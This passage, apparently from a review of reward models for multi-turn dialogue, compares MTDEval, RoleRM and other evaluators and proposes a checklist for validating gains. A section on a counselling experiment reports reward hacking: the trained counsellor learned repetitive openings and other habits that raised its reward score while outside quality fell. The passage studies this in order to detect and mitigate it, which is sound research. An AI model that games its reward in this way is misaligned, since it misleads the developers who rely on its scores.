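The test favours RoleRM, however. The people who ranked the replies in its training data used the benchmark's categories as criteria, and the training data and the benchmark draw on several of the same collections of dialogue. Ding and colleagues kept the benchmark's items out of the training data, but RoleRM was still trained on the same kind of judgement and the same kind of text, while the other reward models were trained mostly on general data.

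Even so, the result is useful to a developer who needs to choose the next reply in one kind of conversation. Careful labels on final replies from that kind of conversation may help more than general data whose differences are spread over many turns. But those labels won't show whether the reward model can compare two complete conversations.

### Learning from several LLM judges

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, tried to get around the biases of a single LLM judge by using five. They took about 11,000 pairs of Chinese dialogues, each with two to ten turns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each compared the two dialogues in every pair, on ten separate qualities and overall. The resulting model, MTDEval, gives one score to a dialogue. The probability that dialogue B is better than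 dialogue A is

P = Φ((f(B) − f(A)) / √2),

where f is the score and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, does the same job as σ in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Training also estimates how reliable each judge is, so that more reliable judges count for more. Suppose three judges are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time. The first prefers B and the other two prefer A. If B is better, the chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108. If A is better, it is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042. Starting from even odds, the probability that B is better is therefore 72%, although a majority vote would choose A.

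The calculation assumes that the judges make unrelated mistakes. If all five favour long replies, the method treats their agreement as strong evidence that the longer dialogue is better. Tang, Feng and colleagues warn that biases in the judges can carry over to MTDEval.

The tests of MTDEval are more convincing than those of MUSIC because the labels come from people. The table shows accuracy on pairs without ties, where guessing would score 50%. MTDEval was built from ArmoRM, a scalar reward model. The last column gives the best result among four of the five judges.

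| Test set | ArmoRM | MTDEval | Best LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 80.5% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 69.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| Daily-MTD (everyday dialogue) | 76.4% | 81.9% | 80.7% |
| xDial-IEval (empathetic chatbots) | 84.6% | 86.1% | 90.1% |

MTDEval matched or slightly beat its teachers on three of the four sets. It did less well at giving a dialogue an absolute grade. On MT-Bench, its scores correlated at 0.59 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o.

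Tang, Feng and colleagues left the part of ArmoRM that reads the dialogue unchanged and trained only a small network that turns its output into a score. Accuracy on MT-Bench still rose by 11 points. ArmoRM must already have represented much of the information needed to compare the dialogues, but its original scoring made poor use of it. A developer may therefore be able to improve an existing reward model on conversations by training only a small network.

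ArmoRM's results also help fill the gap in evidence about everyday chat. For Daily-MTD, each of ten students talked to two chatbots for two to ten turns. Each pair probably compares one student's conversations with the two chatbots, in which case the histories differ from the first reply onward. ArmoRM got 76.4% right without the new training, so it still did better than guessing when comparing whole conversations.

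Removing one of the five judges or adding a sixth changed accuracy only a little. Dropping DeepSeek-R1, which Tang, Feng and colleagues considered the most reliable, lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Adding OpenAI's o4-mini raised it by at most 2.2 points and slightly lowered it on one test. Training on all five judges still beat training on any one of them, so a second or third judge is probably worth adding.

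### From a better score to better conversations

Higher accuracy doesn't always produce better replies, which are usually what a developer wants. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between scores on *RewardBench 2* and results in best-of-16, but they used single prompts, such as maths problems, coding exercises and factual questions. The same correlation may not hold when each choice affects the rest of a conversation.

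The correlation also depended on the subject. Scores on factuality predicted results best overall, and scores on mathematics predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. Scores on staying on topic were much less predictive. A test that resembles the intended use is therefore a better guide for developers than a general average.

The benefit of higher accuracy quickly levelled off in training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models of similar quality, as long as the reward model suited the language model being trained. These language models scored close to the 60.3 reached by a comparable model trained directly on the same preference pairs, without a reward model. Going by these results, a gain of one or two points like MUSIC's might make no visible difference in training.

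A high-scoring reward model could lose its advantage if it was a poor match for the language model being trained. Results fell most when the two were built on different underlying models, but they also fell when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts than those used to train the language model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of simply downloading the top scorer.

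In the MUSIC experiment, Li and colleagues built both reward models from the same Gemma model that wrote the replies. This doesn't bias the comparison between the two reward models, but their advantage over using no reward model might be smaller if a different model wrote the replies.

### Reward hacking over several turns

Even a reward model with decent accuracy can stop being useful once a language model learns to exploit it. For example, in a counselling experiment, Baldo and colleagues first trained the counsellor, a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to write one reply at a time to conversation histories from a private set of 10,000. That run ended in reward hacking, with most replies opening with "Okay".

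Training on longer exchanges might have prevented this. A reward model that scores one reply can't detect that the counsellor opens every reply the same way, but one that is given the counsellor's own earlier replies could penalise the repetition. Each exchange in the second experiment started from a real conversation. The counsellor then took turns with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, which played the patient, until the counsellor had written up to four replies. The reward model scored each reply given everything before it, and the average of these scores was the reward for the exchange.

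The reward score rose throughout, while the score on MindEval, the outside benchmark, again rose and then fell. The counsellor also developed some of the same habits as before, such as asking several questions at once and ending with a choice between two options.

One possible reason is that the reward model had never learned to penalise repetition. Psychologists' preferences between replies would teach this only if the conversation histories also contained repetition. Averaging may have made things worse, because the exchanges in a group have different histories after the first reply, and ordinary preference training doesn't make scores comparable across histories. The counsellor could then earn a higher reward by steering the patient towards a conversation that the reward model happens to score highly. Baldo and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

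#### Penalties that change during training

Their own remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties while training is under way. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent replies with their reward scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty each time. A smaller model then checks every new reply against the current list, and the reward becomes

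reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

A penalty is removed from the list once the sampled replies no longer trigger it. In longer exchanges, each penalty counts only once, no matter how many of the counsellor's replies trigger it.

The table gives the results of training on one reply at a time.

| | Reward model only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| MindEval, best point in training | 3.69 | 3.92 |
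| MindEval, average over steps 150 to 200 | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| MindEval, step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Reward model's score, steps 150 to 200 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The counsellor trained with penalties had a lower reward score but a higher MindEval score. The difference was largest in how natural and unrepetitive the replies were, where it averaged 3.66 late in training, compared with 2.52 for the counsellor trained without penalties. Its MindEval score also stayed high in the longer exchanges, though Baldo and colleagues publish only curves for these.

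MindEval is separate from the reward model, but three of MindEval's creators also worked on this experiment. The reward model and the conversations are private, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work.

#### Retraining the reward model

Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model itself, much as MUSIC does, by adding pairs that show a fault. They paired highly scored replies that triggered no penalty with replies to the same prompt that triggered at least one. This added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so.

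The retrained reward model was no harder to exploit. The MindEval score still rose and then fell, and the counsellor's old habits were replaced by mostly new ones. Accuracy on the reward model's test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so it did not reveal the problem. Added pairs can correct the faults they contain, but training will still push a language model towards exploiting others, so training on MUSIC pairs will probably have the same result.

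### A procedure for checking an improvement

A developer who has added conversation data to a reward model can check the gain in the following order.

1. Train a comparison model on the same number of pairs, with the new conversations replaced by extra final-reply pairs. Any remaining difference is then due to the kind of data and not the amount. Train each version more than once, since a gap of one or two points can come from a lucky run.
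2. Use a judge and a test set that had no part in making the training data. Pairs from *RankJudge* are suitable if GPT-5.5, which wrote them, didn't also write the training pairs. The contradictions and forgotten instructions are the most useful, because MUSIC doesn't specifically plant either. The test should include whole-conversation pairs if the reward model will have to compare whole conversations.
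3. Have people compare about 200 pairs of conversations, one guided by each reward model, without telling them which is which. With that many pairs, the new model needs to win about 57% of the time before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If the LLM judge reports a much larger win than people do, trust the people.
4. Test conversations that are longer than any in the training data. Li and colleagues simulated at most five new turns, dropped everything over 2,048 tokens and tested three turns, so their results don't show what happens at ten. Use both short and long replies, to keep the effect of more turns separate from the effect of more text.
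5. Check single-turn accuracy section by section, because an average can hide a loss. It also helps to borrow the matching method of Graf and colleagues and score the same final replies with and without the earlier turns. If accuracy rises equally in both versions, the reward model has improved in general, and its handling of conversations has not improved in particular.

If the reward model will be used for training, the developer should then do a short trial run with the intended language model. During the run, the developer should track an outside measure of quality at regular intervals and read a sample of replies for new patterns. If the reward score keeps rising but the outside measure starts to fall, the developer should stop the run and go back to the best earlier version of the language model.
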